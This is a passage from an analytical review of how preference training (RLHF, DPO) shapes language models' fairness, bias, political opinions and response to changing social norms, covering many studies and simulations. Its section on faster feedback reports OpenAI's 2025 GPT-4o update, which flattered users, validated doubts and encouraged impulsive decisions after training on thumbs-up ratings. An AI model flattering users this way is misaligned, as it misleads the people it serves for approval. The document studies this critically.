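If training mainly makes a model follow instructions, perhaps a user can get fair treatment by asking for it. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, using models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. They saved each model after 50 and 100 steps of RLHF, then every 100 steps up to 1,000. All the copies of a given model came from the same run, so differences between them are due to the amount of preference training. This design isolates that effect much better than a comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

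One test used BBQ, a set of questions designed to show whether a model relies on stereotypes. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The bias score is 0 when the answers that pick someone follow and contradict the stereotype equally often, and 1 when they all follow it.

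The score stayed near 0 in the smaller models and rose to about 0.20 in the larger ones. In the largest model, adding a sentence that asked it to avoid stereotypes cut the score by about 43%. Having it first write out how to avoid them cut the score by about 84%. More RLHF also lowered the score, even without the request, but lowered it most when the model was given the request without the writing step.

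Bias was already fairly low on race, gender identity and sexual orientation, and higher on age, disability and physical appearance. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that people trying to provoke the model during data collection had more often used the first three subjects. If so, preference training did teach the model something about fairness on those subjects, because the comparisons contrasted a bigoted answer with a decent one, and it taught less about subjects such as age, where there were fewer such comparisons. That would fit with Bhatia and colleagues' results.

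In one test, the researchers took real students' exam scores and grades, described each student once as Black and once as white, and asked the model whether a professor should admit them to a popular law school class. They compared the probability of a "yes" for the two descriptions. In one condition, the professor added that the recommendation should be fair and in no way based on race or gender.

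With that instruction, after 50 steps of RLHF, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit a student described as Black. It reached parity at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps it was 10 points *more* likely to admit the Black student. If the model also wrote out its reasoning first, it passed parity at about 200 steps. Without the instruction, more training reduced the discrimination against Black students but never removed it.

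Taken literally, the instruction rules out a preference in either direction, so the early and later copies both broke it. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which result is best, and note that favouring a historically disadvantaged group may be justified in some settings, where the law allows it. People disagree sharply about whether that is fair. In this experiment, the answer a professor got depended on when the developer happened to stop training.

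The test covers only two races, and the researchers did not systematically vary the wording. They also trained each model size only once, so the results can't show whether a second run would cross parity at the same point. The test is good evidence that more preference training can change how a model treats people, but much weaker evidence about how any other model would treat them after such training.

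Preference training made no clear difference on WinoGender, where changes in the model's answers came almost entirely from the wording of the request. With no instruction, the model's use of "her" had a correlation of about 0.6 with women's share of each occupation. The largest model brought this close to 0 when the researchers asked it to think about avoiding stereotypes, mainly by writing "their". It brought the correlation close to 1 when they gave it the employment figures and asked it to match them. The model could follow either idea of fairness after only 50 training steps.

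Ganguli and colleagues called this ability *moral self-correction*. Later, *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) tested whether a smaller model, Mistral-7B, could also judge the answers it had corrected. Self-correction improved its judgement, but the model still told good answers from bad less often than it produced good ones. A model can evidently learn to give the answer people want when they mention bias without being a reliable judge of bias. It is unclear how far this applies to much larger models.

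### Whose opinions finished models match

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They compared the probabilities each model gave the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, much as Elle later did with reward models. A perfect match again scores 1, and when the options form a scale, a near miss scores higher than a distant one. By this measure, most models were about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

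The next table compares two pretrained models, davinci and j1-grande, with two that the same companies had tuned using human feedback.

| Political group | davinci (OpenAI) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | j1-grande (AI21) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
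| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

In this study, OpenAI's tuned model matched every group less well than the pretrained one did, including liberals, but its match score fell by 0.11 with the very conservative and only 0.05 with liberals. People often cite the study as evidence that human feedback makes models liberal, but the lower match with liberals complicates that reading. AI21's tuned model moved away from conservatives and stayed about level with liberals. Santurkar and colleagues found a similar shift towards the views of educated and wealthy people.

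Part of the loss comes from overconfidence. Suppose 60% of liberals answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that answers at random scores 0.90 with them, while a model that gives yes a probability of 99% scores only 0.61, although it agrees with most of them. OpenAI's tuned model was similarly overconfident, giving Joe Biden more than 99% approval. The arithmetic in the previous section suggests that strong optimisation produces this overconfidence when raters are divided, though supervised fine-tuning could also have contributed.

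The study can't separate those causes because it tested only finished models. The companies had published little about how they made these models, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that even j1-grande may have had some instruction tuning. The lean also varied by subject, and some generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group helped a little but did not remove any of the main mismatches.

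The groups that every model represented poorly included people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. The pretrained models already represented older people poorly before any rater was involved, so the fact that none of the 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey was 65 or older cannot fully explain that result.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that preference tuning and related methods improved models' abilities in several languages but created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from and about different countries. Both effects can occur together because a model can become more useful to people in a country without its answers moving closer to their opinions. They traced the uneven effects to developers' design decisions, which were not intended to produce them.

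### Open statements and hidden associations

A model that gives impeccable answers about racial equality may still associate a way of speaking with a bad job. Hofmann and colleagues looked for such associations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, adapting an old linguistics experiment in which people hear the same words in two accents and then judge the speakers. They put a tweet into a prompt that never mentions race, such as "He says … He is", once in African American Language and once in standard American English. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to words like "brilliant" as the next word.

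Hofmann and colleagues found that the models with the strongest hidden biases appeared to be ones whose developers had used human feedback. However, these were off-the-shelf products that differed in many ways besides preference training. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) therefore did the training themselves. They measured Llama 3 8B's associations before and after training it on Anthropic's comparisons with DPO and two other methods.

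Before training, the model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American Language, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the training methods changed this pattern much. DPO strengthened the link between the listed traits and African American Language by an average of 0.175 on a logarithmic scale, making a typical trait about 19% more likely after the dialect relative to standard English. The increase varied little between traits, with a standard deviation of 0.031, so the balance between favourable and unfavourable traits stayed about the same.

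Supervised fine-tuning before DPO cut that average change to 0.053. Barnhart and colleagues say that fine-tuning "calcifies" a model's biases. Their result agrees well with *Value Drifts*, although they measured something quite different from a stance on immigration. Associations with explicit labels such as "Black" and "White" were easier to change but harder to measure, because there are a limited number of such labels to test.

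Almost every model in the study also linked African American Language to less prestigious jobs. This pattern was strongest when the two sets of tweets were not translations of each other, so differences in topic may explain some of it.

The overall pattern persisted even when Barnhart and colleagues trained on examples in African American Language, which they produced by having GPT-3.5 translate 74,806 of Anthropic's examples. They also tested Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had given far more training than a university team could afford. It distinguished less between favourable and neutral traits, but linked nearly all of them to standard English. The researchers concluded that current methods seem to change a model's biases only by introducing new ones. They could not tell which stage of Llama's training was responsible, because they had only the finished model.

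The study trained only a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model, and its comparisons were about harmlessness in general and did not reward equal treatment of dialects. It is therefore good evidence that ordinary preference data leaves the model's associations with dialects unchanged, but it provides little evidence about the effect of data designed to change them. Such data would be hard to design, because a rater would have to notice a bias that no single answer shows.

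Barnhart and colleagues suggest that hidden associations may be closer to a model's true moral values than its open statements are. That seems doubtful, if only because the two can conflict. When they gave photographs of people to a version of Llama that accepts images, it associated the most extreme traits, good and bad, with white people. When given only text, it associated those traits with African American Language. It isn't obvious why either result should reflect the model's true values. Hidden associations still matter in practice because a cover letter processed by software usually shows how the applicant writes but doesn't state the applicant's race.

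In the implicit association test, people tend to be slower to sort words into pairings that go against a common association. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on models that reason at length before answering, counting the tokens (words and word pieces) each model wrote instead of seconds. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 used more tokens when the information went against an association, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more when the information fitted the association on the tests of race and gender.

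Lee and Lai link the reversal to Claude's safety mechanisms, which appear to make it deliberate more in sensitive contexts. Training to avoid stereotypes could have caused this. But the three companies' models differ in almost everything, so nobody can attribute the difference to preference training specifically. A longer chain of reasoning also does no harm by itself. The models date from early 2025 and are several generations old.

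Extra reasoning may reduce a model's implicit bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers on association tests with reasoning on and off. Reasoning cut the measured bias by up to 91%, though the effect varied widely between models and kinds of bias. Most results on hidden associations come from models that answered immediately, so they may overstate the bias of a current model that reasons before answering. They would still apply where a company turns reasoning off to save money, so two applicants who sent the same cover letter to two employers could be treated differently only because one employer had turned it off.

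## What happens to a trained model when norms change

A model's parameters do not change after training stops, so a new norm of fairness can affect its answers only through new instructions or further training. Further training with human feedback requires collecting new judgements from raters, then retraining the reward model and the language model. Each step takes time, and some routine practices favour the old norm.

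### Where the delays arise

Suppose that over several years a country comes to believe part-time staff should earn the same hourly rate as full-time staff for the same work. Raters will probably keep applying the old norm as long as their guidelines contain it, and quality control can add to the delay. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", meaning labels that change over time, as a common source of error in preference data, and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits. These make sense when raters have become careless. But if calibration means comparing raters' choices with answers the company agreed on two years ago, it will flag the raters whose views on part-time pay have changed.

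Collecting new comparisons takes about six weeks under the kind of contract Lambert describes. The new comparisons may still contain little information about the norm, since Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in standard comparisons seldom differ in the views they express. *COPR* (2024), a paper on updating models as preferences change, notes that the usual procedure then requires a developer to update the fine-tuned model, the reward model and the final language model. If the developer replaced only the reward model, training would still start from a fine-tuned model that had learned the old norm from its example answers.

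Release adds a further delay, though it may be short. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in ChatGPT, each involving new training after pretraining. At that pace, a company could probably release a model trained on new comparisons within a few months. But businesses that have downloaded an open model may keep using the old version for years.

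Recognising that a norm has changed is probably the slowest part of updating a model. Four years after American support for same-sex marriage peaked in Gallup's polls, the fall in support was only just larger than chance would explain. A developer that waited for clear evidence of the fall would have spent longer waiting than on all the technical steps combined.

A model can also describe a new norm correctly without applying it. With recent pretraining text or a web search, it may report that most people now favour equal hourly pay for part-time staff. But if a manager asks it to draft a pay policy without mentioning public opinion, the draft depends on the model's default behaviour, which may still follow the old norm. A test that only asked the model what the public thinks would not detect this.

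### Why old comparisons outvote new ones

Suppose a developer has 100,000 old comparisons between an answer supporting equal hourly pay and one opposing it, and raters preferred the supporting answer in 30% of them. The developer then collects 20,000 new comparisons, in which raters prefer the supporting answer 70% of the time. In the pooled data, the supporting answer wins 30,000 + 14,000 = 44,000 of 120,000 comparisons, or 36.7%. A reward model trained on the pooled data therefore still gives the supporting answer the lower score, although most current raters prefer it.

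The next table shows how the result changes with the amount of new data. The last column uses the exact solution for the trained model, with a penalty weight β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

| Comparisons used in training | Support for equal pay | Score gap | How often the model supports equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 old | 30.0% | −0.85 | 1 answer in 4,800 |
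| 100,000 old and 20,000 new | 36.7% | −0.55 | 1 answer in 240 |
| 100,000 old and 100,000 new | 50.0% | 0 | 1 answer in 2 |
| 100,000 old and 200,000 new | 56.7% | +0.27 | 94% of answers |
| 20,000 new | 70.0% | +0.85 | all but 1 answer in 4,800 |

Support is 20 points below half in the old comparisons and 20 points above half in the new ones, so the developer needs as many new comparisons as old ones to reach a tie, and more than 100,000 to reverse the result. At 20,000 a year, reversing it would take over five years. If support had risen only to 60%, the developer would need more than 200,000 new comparisons.

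Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that standard training methods treat this kind of change as noise, because they give outdated comparisons the same weight as recent ones. In real datasets, unlike in the example, old comparisons usually contain answers from older models, so a reward model might partly learn to tell old comparisons from recent ones. Developers may also throw old comparisons away, but outsiders don't know how many they keep.

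### Discounting old comparisons

Deleting the old data would solve the problem for part-time pay, but it would also remove many comparisons that are still useful. Son and colleagues' method keeps the old data but gives it less weight. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula but lets an answer's score change over time. To estimate the current scores, training multiplies each comparison's weight by γ^age, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and the newest comparisons have an age of zero. With γ at 0.95, a comparison 14 time steps old has about half the weight of a new one, and a comparison 99 steps old has 0.6% of it. In the part-time pay example, the supporting answer would score higher once each old comparison had less than a fifth of the weight of a new one. If all the old comparisons were five years older than the new ones, their weight would have to fall by more than about 28% a year.

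The researchers built this weighting into DPO and called the result non-stationary DPO, where "non-stationary" means that preferences change over time. They tested it on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using simulated changes. In one test, they shifted the preferred answers to survey questions on global issues from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion over 100 time steps. On questions not in the training data, non-stationary DPO predicted the second country's preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing.

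In another test, one reward model supplied the preferences up to a certain date and a different one supplied them afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences, ordinary methods did up to 20% worse. When it reversed 70% or less, the two approaches performed about equally.

Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO. A model could in principle have learned that preferences differed between early and late time steps, and applied the late ones. In the survey test, adding the time steps made no significant difference. This is some evidence that information about timing doesn't automatically change a model's behaviour, but the model was small and old, and the time steps were just numbers with no connection to real events.

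Discounting makes estimates less precise because it makes less use of the data. For a simple class of models, Son and colleagues proved an upper limit on the loss from using estimated preferences instead of the true current ones. This limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while the usual limit for unchanging preferences shrinks with the square root. Halving it therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The best γ discounts more steeply when preferences change more, but to calculate it with their formula, the developer must know in advance how much preferences could have changed in total.

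A single γ also discounts every subject at the same rate. A three-year-old judgement about which proof is correct is as good as a new one, but one of the same age about changing one's gender may be out of date. The discounting would be a particular problem for fairness, which seldom comes up. If the roughly 3,000 comparisons about justice and rights in Anthropic's public dataset were spread evenly over 100 time steps, a γ of 0.95 would give them the combined weight of about 600 new ones. A separate rate for each topic seems preferable, but then someone has to decide which norms have been changing.

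Son and colleagues acknowledge that the method produces a fixed model, so as preferences change after release, users will still get answers based on earlier ones.

### Methods that protect old preferences

Another line of research, continual learning, tries to update a model without collecting all the data again. It trains the model on a series of tasks while limiting how much it forgets of the earlier ones. Papers on continual learning often cite changing opinions as a motivation, but their experiments mostly test something else.

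*CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of COVID-19, where government policy and public attitudes changed between the first outbreak and widespread immunity. Its experiment, however, used summaries of Reddit posts. The model first learned which summaries people preferred for posts about relationships, then did the same for 28 other subjects, such as books, travel and cooking. Preferences about summaries probably don't conflict much between those subjects.

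CPPO modifies the PPO algorithm by treating answers differently according to their score and probability. If an answer is likely and scores high, training reinforces it and protects it from later changes. If it is likely but scores low, training changes it more strongly and protects it less. This could help when a norm reverses, because the old answer would now score low and training would move the model away from it. But the reward model would have to learn the reversal first, and the derivation of CPPO assumes that the new reward model agrees with the old one on old prompts.

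In the experiment, forgetting also counted as a fault. After the reward model learned the second set of subjects, its accuracy on the first set fell from 74.4% to 72.0% with a method that protects earlier learning, and to 69.7% without it. The smaller drop is clearly better for summaries, but a developer would want accuracy to fall on comparisons about part-time pay that raters made before the norm changed.

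*COPR* has a similar difficulty. Its method keeps a sample of earlier data, usually 5%, and penalises the model for moving away from the best behaviour on earlier tasks. The penalty grows for as long as the model strays too far. The researchers trained a model in turn to answer questions, summarise posts and complete film reviews in a positive tone. It scored 0.860, 0.783 and 0.679, close to the 0.867, 0.799 and 0.692 of a fully retrained model.

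A model can do all three tasks well, but it can't both support and oppose equal pay by default. If the 5% sample included old comparisons about part-time pay, the penalty would resist the change more strongly as the model learned the new norm. *COPR* also treats retraining on all the old and new data together as the best achievable result. When the old and new comparisons contradict each other, such retraining would bring back the pooling problem.

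Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Beyond Static Models*, that continual training on preferences has to reweight competing preferences instead of treating everything from the past as equally reusable. When a norm changes, the algorithm still needs information about which preferences are out of date, which the comparisons alone do not supply.

### Slipping back towards earlier training

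Even if training on a new norm succeeds, the effect may not last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that further fine-tuning tends to move models back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They compare this to two connected springs, a stiff one for the pretraining dataset and a soft one for the much smaller dataset used afterwards. When something pulls on both, the soft spring stretches much more.

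In one experiment, the researchers split a dataset into three equal parts, fine-tuned three Llama models on one part after another, and saved a copy of each model after each part. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier copies, and earlier copies on answers from later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower training error in every case, although the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721).

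In another experiment, they trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models that had seen more positive or safe examples lost that behaviour faster at first, before the decline levelled off. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

Part of the drop shows only that the models learned from the second set of examples, which directly contradicted the first. The levelling off is better evidence that they were returning to their pretrained behaviour. The tests covered sentiment and safety, so it is uncertain whether norms of fairness behave the same way. If they do, a developer could teach a model the new norm on part-time pay with a small set of comparisons, then lose some of the change by training the model on something unrelated.

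The model would not necessarily return to the norm that raters held before. Pretraining text contains norms from many periods. A new model's pretraining data will include more recent text, but it will usually still include the older text, so recent opinion starts at a disadvantage much like the one in the pooled example.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on Ji and colleagues' account. It reports that the training examples most likely to cause reversion are those that differ most from what the model already predicts. Comparisons that express a new norm would often differ in this way. A developer who removed such examples to protect earlier safety training might therefore remove the evidence that the norm had changed.

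### Changed minds and inconsistent answers

All these methods require a way to tell whether a new judgement reflects a new norm or just an inconsistent rater. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied how often people change their answers to a question of fairness, namely which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

The researchers described each hypothetical patient by eight features, including the number of children who depended on them, the years of life a transplant would add, their time on the waiting list, how much they drank before diagnosis and any past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, with no more than three days between sessions. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order and the positions of the patients so that participants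 would not recognise the repeats. The results are for the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

When participants saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the considerations were more evenly balanced.

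The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then divided participants at the median on both measures of stability. About three-quarters were either stable on both (147 people) or unstable on both (153).

Unstable participants' choices were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate Bradley-Terry model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a small language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points, but that model was less accurate for all groups. For the most unstable participants, a model trained on one session generally made more errors as time passed. This trend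 was significant for three of the four training sessions.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability was not just random noise, partly because people were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult. But the Bradley-Terry formula predicts more inconsistent answers when two options have nearly equal scores, so a person with fixed values and some randomness in their answers would show the same pattern.

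Two hypothetical participants show why choices alone can't establish whether someone has changed their mind. Each sees the same pair of patients ten times over five sessions and chooses patient A seven times. The first person finds the choice difficult, and their three choices of B are scattered across the sessions. The second chooses A seven times in a row, decides that time on the waiting list should matter more, and chooses B from then on. Both have a stability of 70%, and a reward model trained on either person's ten choices gives A the same advantage. That is a reasonable summary of the first person's views, but the second person now prefers B.

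The order of the answers would distinguish these two people, but ordinary preference datasets seldom include it, since most comparisons are judged once, by one person. Even a lasting change is ambiguous. The more stable participants gradually relied more on the feature they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggest that this could reflect mental fatigue, which a developer might want to ignore, or more settled views, which it might want to follow. They conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

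The study can't show how quickly society's norms change because it covered only days, a limitation noted in the paper. Gallup's measure of support for same-sex marriage rose 44 points in the 26 years to 2022, which is less than a tenth of a point every two weeks. A study with 404 participants couldn't detect so small a change when answers vary by 6% to 20%. Individual changes can also cancel out. If one person in ten switches from A to B and another one in ten switches from B to A, the group's norm stays the same.

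A society's norms can change without anyone changing their mind, as young people grow up and older people die. This could matter a good deal, since age groups differed by 26 points on same-sex marriage in Gallup's latest poll. A study that follows the same people would miss this kind of change, but a developer could detect it by giving the same comparisons to a new representative sample every year, as pollsters do. At a dollar or more per comparison, having 1,000 people judge 20 pairs each would cost at least $20,000, far less than the $500,000 contracts that Lambert describes.

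### Slower and faster feedback

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension to collect feedback over a longer period, described in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026). It asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again after a related event. For example, if someone asks for travel advice and later receives a booking confirmation, the extension asks whether they would now rate the advice differently. It also asks permission before sharing any browsing history from the time in between.

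Eight people used the extension for two weeks, producing 182 recorded conversations, 71 of them with follow-up ratings. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants said they had checked the advice against other sources or seen how it turned out. With only eight participants, the study is more a trial of the method than evidence about users in general. The follow-up ratings also measure whether advice was good for the person who received it, which can differ from whether it was fair to others. Someone may be delighted with how they divided an inheritance while their sister thinks it was unfair.

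Companies have also tried using faster feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

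In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including the new ratings signal, the use of memory and fresher data. Together, it said, these had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The checks before release had mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' positive response.

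The episode concerned flattery, but fast feedback would probably cause a similar problem for norms of fairness. Suppose two brothers are arguing over their mother's estate and each asks a chatbot for advice. The brother who cared for her may give a thumbs-up to an answer that awards him a larger share, while the other gives one to an answer that recommends equal shares. Training on both ratings would teach the model to agree with whoever is asking, even though the brothers might have accepted the same rule for another family. More ratings, or more recent ones, wouldn't fix this, because people would still be judging their own cases.

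The rollback also shows that a company can change a released model's behaviour within days if it can return to an earlier version. A developer following a new norm has no earlier version that reflects it, and has to decide what the new behaviour should be before training the model.

### Following nine centuries of text

An experiment that followed real changes in norms could take decades, so *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates them with historical text. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of books, legal documents and other writing from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text to stand in for people of the time. They then measured each model's values with 5,104 questions covering 19 aspects of morality and worldview.

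In the "follow" test, a second model receives preference comparisons from the stand-in for each century in turn, and the researchers measure how similar its values are to that century's. The total is the sum of these similarities, each of which is at most 1. The "predict" test gives more credit for resembling later centuries, so its totals are on a different scale.

The simplest method trains on each century's preferences as they arrive. The alternatives first project the preferences forward with a straight line or a curve fitted to past centuries. Each method either continues from the previous century's model or restarts from the original one.

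| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences, continuing | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Current preferences, restarting | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Straight-line projection, continuing | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Straight-line projection, restarting | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Curved projection, continuing | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
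| Curved projection, restarting | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

With DPO, training on current preferences scored best in both tests, so trying to predict moral change did not help even when prediction was the goal. With RLHF, the curved projection scored best in both when it restarted each century. Qiu and colleagues attribute this partly to stability, since some of the other combinations made the model worse at following instructions. They call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. The table has no row for a model that never updates, which makes it hard to tell how much of any score comes from following change rather than from values that all nine stand-ins share.

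The stand-ins are less reliable than the scores suggest. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text before the researchers trained it on medieval writing, so the 13th-century model probably still reflects a good deal of 21st-century thinking. Qiu and colleagues report that the stand-ins have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Nearly all the documents are in English, and surviving books and legal records mostly contain the views of literate and powerful people, seldom a serf's view of a fair rent.

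Century-long steps are also much too long to capture the changes that matter to a developer, and shorter trends can reverse. A straight line through Gallup's figures for same-sex marriage in 2015 and 2022 would have predicted about 77% support in 2026, but the actual figure was 65%. The predict test gives credit for resembling later centuries on the assumption that later values represent progress. Many people would accept that assumption for the abolition of slavery, but it is a strange basis for scoring a norm that people still dispute.

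### Testing a deployed model

None of these studies followed a deployed model through a real change in a norm. Old comparisons probably slow a model's response to a new norm, but no one has measured how long the delay lasts in a commercial product.

A direct test would be to ask successive versions of a chatbot the same questions and compare their answers with a long-running poll. The questions would have to include requests for advice as well as questions about public opinion, and cover some norms that had stayed steady over the same period. The steady norms matter because new versions differ in many ways, and a general tendency to give more cautious answers could easily look like a response to changing opinion. If answers moved with the poll on the norms that had changed but stayed the same on the others, it would be more plausible that the chatbot was tracking opinion.

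## How language models affect the norms they learn from

People ask chatbots whether a will is fair or how to share the housework, and some of them probably adopt the views in the answers. Developers then train later models on what people write, choose and click. A new model may therefore learn partly from opinions that an earlier model influenced, and pass them on. Research on updating models usually leaves out this influence and treats society's norms as changing independently of the models.

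In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger and colleagues, warned of value lock-in, in which a model trained on language from one moment could preserve temporary values and norms after society had moved on. The paper credited Bender and colleagues (2021) with the point that lock-in could also impede social movements that try to shift power by changing language. It also described a feedback loop in which, if models influence the words and categories people use, those categories become more common in later training data.

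Retraining can correct a model that is merely out of date. But if the model has also influenced the people who supply the new data, it may learn a version of its own earlier answers.

There is good evidence that language models influence people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. It also cites a study in which short conversations with an AI weakened deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites research suggesting that ChatGPT's advice can affect people's moral views without their noticing. There is much less evidence that these changed views end up in later training data and change the next model. Researchers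 have mostly studied that step with mathematics and simulations.

### A simulation of people and their assistants

Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. Sixty numbers describe each person's values, 40 for values that matter to the whole society and 20 for those that matter to a local community. Another 60 numbers, called the environment, describe the values that would serve that person best in current conditions. The environment drifts slowly and sometimes jumps. People do better when their values are close to it.

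At each step, the assistant updates its estimate of the user's values, and the user's values respond to both the assistant and the environment:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (user's values − old estimate)

new values = old values + α × (assistant's estimate − old values) + w × (environment − old values)

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns about the user, α is how strongly it influences them, and w is how fast the user learns from the world directly. The paper calls α "alignment strength" but notes that this use of the term may not be standard. Under the full rule, users also change slightly at random and move towards their neighbours in a social network. By default, λ and α are both 0.1 and w is 0.05.

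Suppose the user, the assistant's estimate and the environment all start at 0 on the same scale, and the environment jumps to 1. After one step the user has moved to 0.05, but the estimate is still 0 because it depends on the user's previous value. On the next step the environment pulls the user forward by 0.0475 and the assistant pulls them back by 0.005, so they reach 0.0925 instead of the 0.0975 they would have reached without the assistant. The difference is small, but it recurs because the estimate is always an average of the user's past values.

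If the environment drifts steadily in one direction, the user and the assistant eventually move at the same speed as the environment but stay a fixed distance behind it. With v as the drift per step:

user's lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

At the default settings, users lag 40v behind the environment, so they hold the values that suited the world 40 steps ago. The assistant's estimate trails the user by v/λ, or 10v, so its influence pulls the user back by 0.1 × 10v = v at every step. To offset this and keep pace with the environment, the user must gain 2v per step by learning from it. The user learns 5% of the remaining distance per step, so that distance has to be 40v. Without any AI influence, learning would only have to supply v, and the lag would be 20v. The assistant's estimate is 50v behind the environment, so it carries out tasks using the values that suited the world 50 steps ago.

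The next table applies the formula to other settings, with w still at 0.05. It gives the user's lag in steps.

| Strength of AI influence | Slow-learning assistant (λ = 0.01) | Default (λ = 0.1) | Fast-learning assistant (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Default (α = 0.1) | 220 | 40 | 24 |
| Strong (α = 0.4) | 820 | 100 | 36 |

Faster learning removes most of the extra delay, though it never brings the lag below 20 steps. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updates could also make an assistant's behaviour swing back and forth.

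Users might not notice that they had fallen behind. In the simulation, people use an assistant less as the gap between its estimate and their own values grows, regardless of how far both are from the environment. That gap is 10v whatever the value of α, so an assistant that strongly holds its user back seems as accurate as one with hardly any influence. At the default drift of 0.002 per step, the usage formula gives more than 99%. The paper calls this a trust trap and adds that flattery would hide even this small gap, making the trap harder to escape.

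### Sudden changes and fixed values

To simulate a sudden change in norms, the researchers moved the environment by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until people were doing 90% as well as before. Recovery took longer when AI influence was stronger. It took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, meaning that the pull was strong and the estimate outdated. In a run with a larger jump of 1.5, people with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α at 0.5 stayed far from the new environment and kept using their assistants.

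The second group was probably recovering slowly, although the paper describes it as trapped. The paper's appendix proves that the effect of a single shock always fades. With the other settings at their defaults, the equations imply that half the gap closes in about 14 steps without AI influence, 25 steps with α at 0.1, and 80 steps with α at 0.5. The run ended 120 steps after the shock, when the group with α at 0.5 would still have had more than a third of the gap to close.

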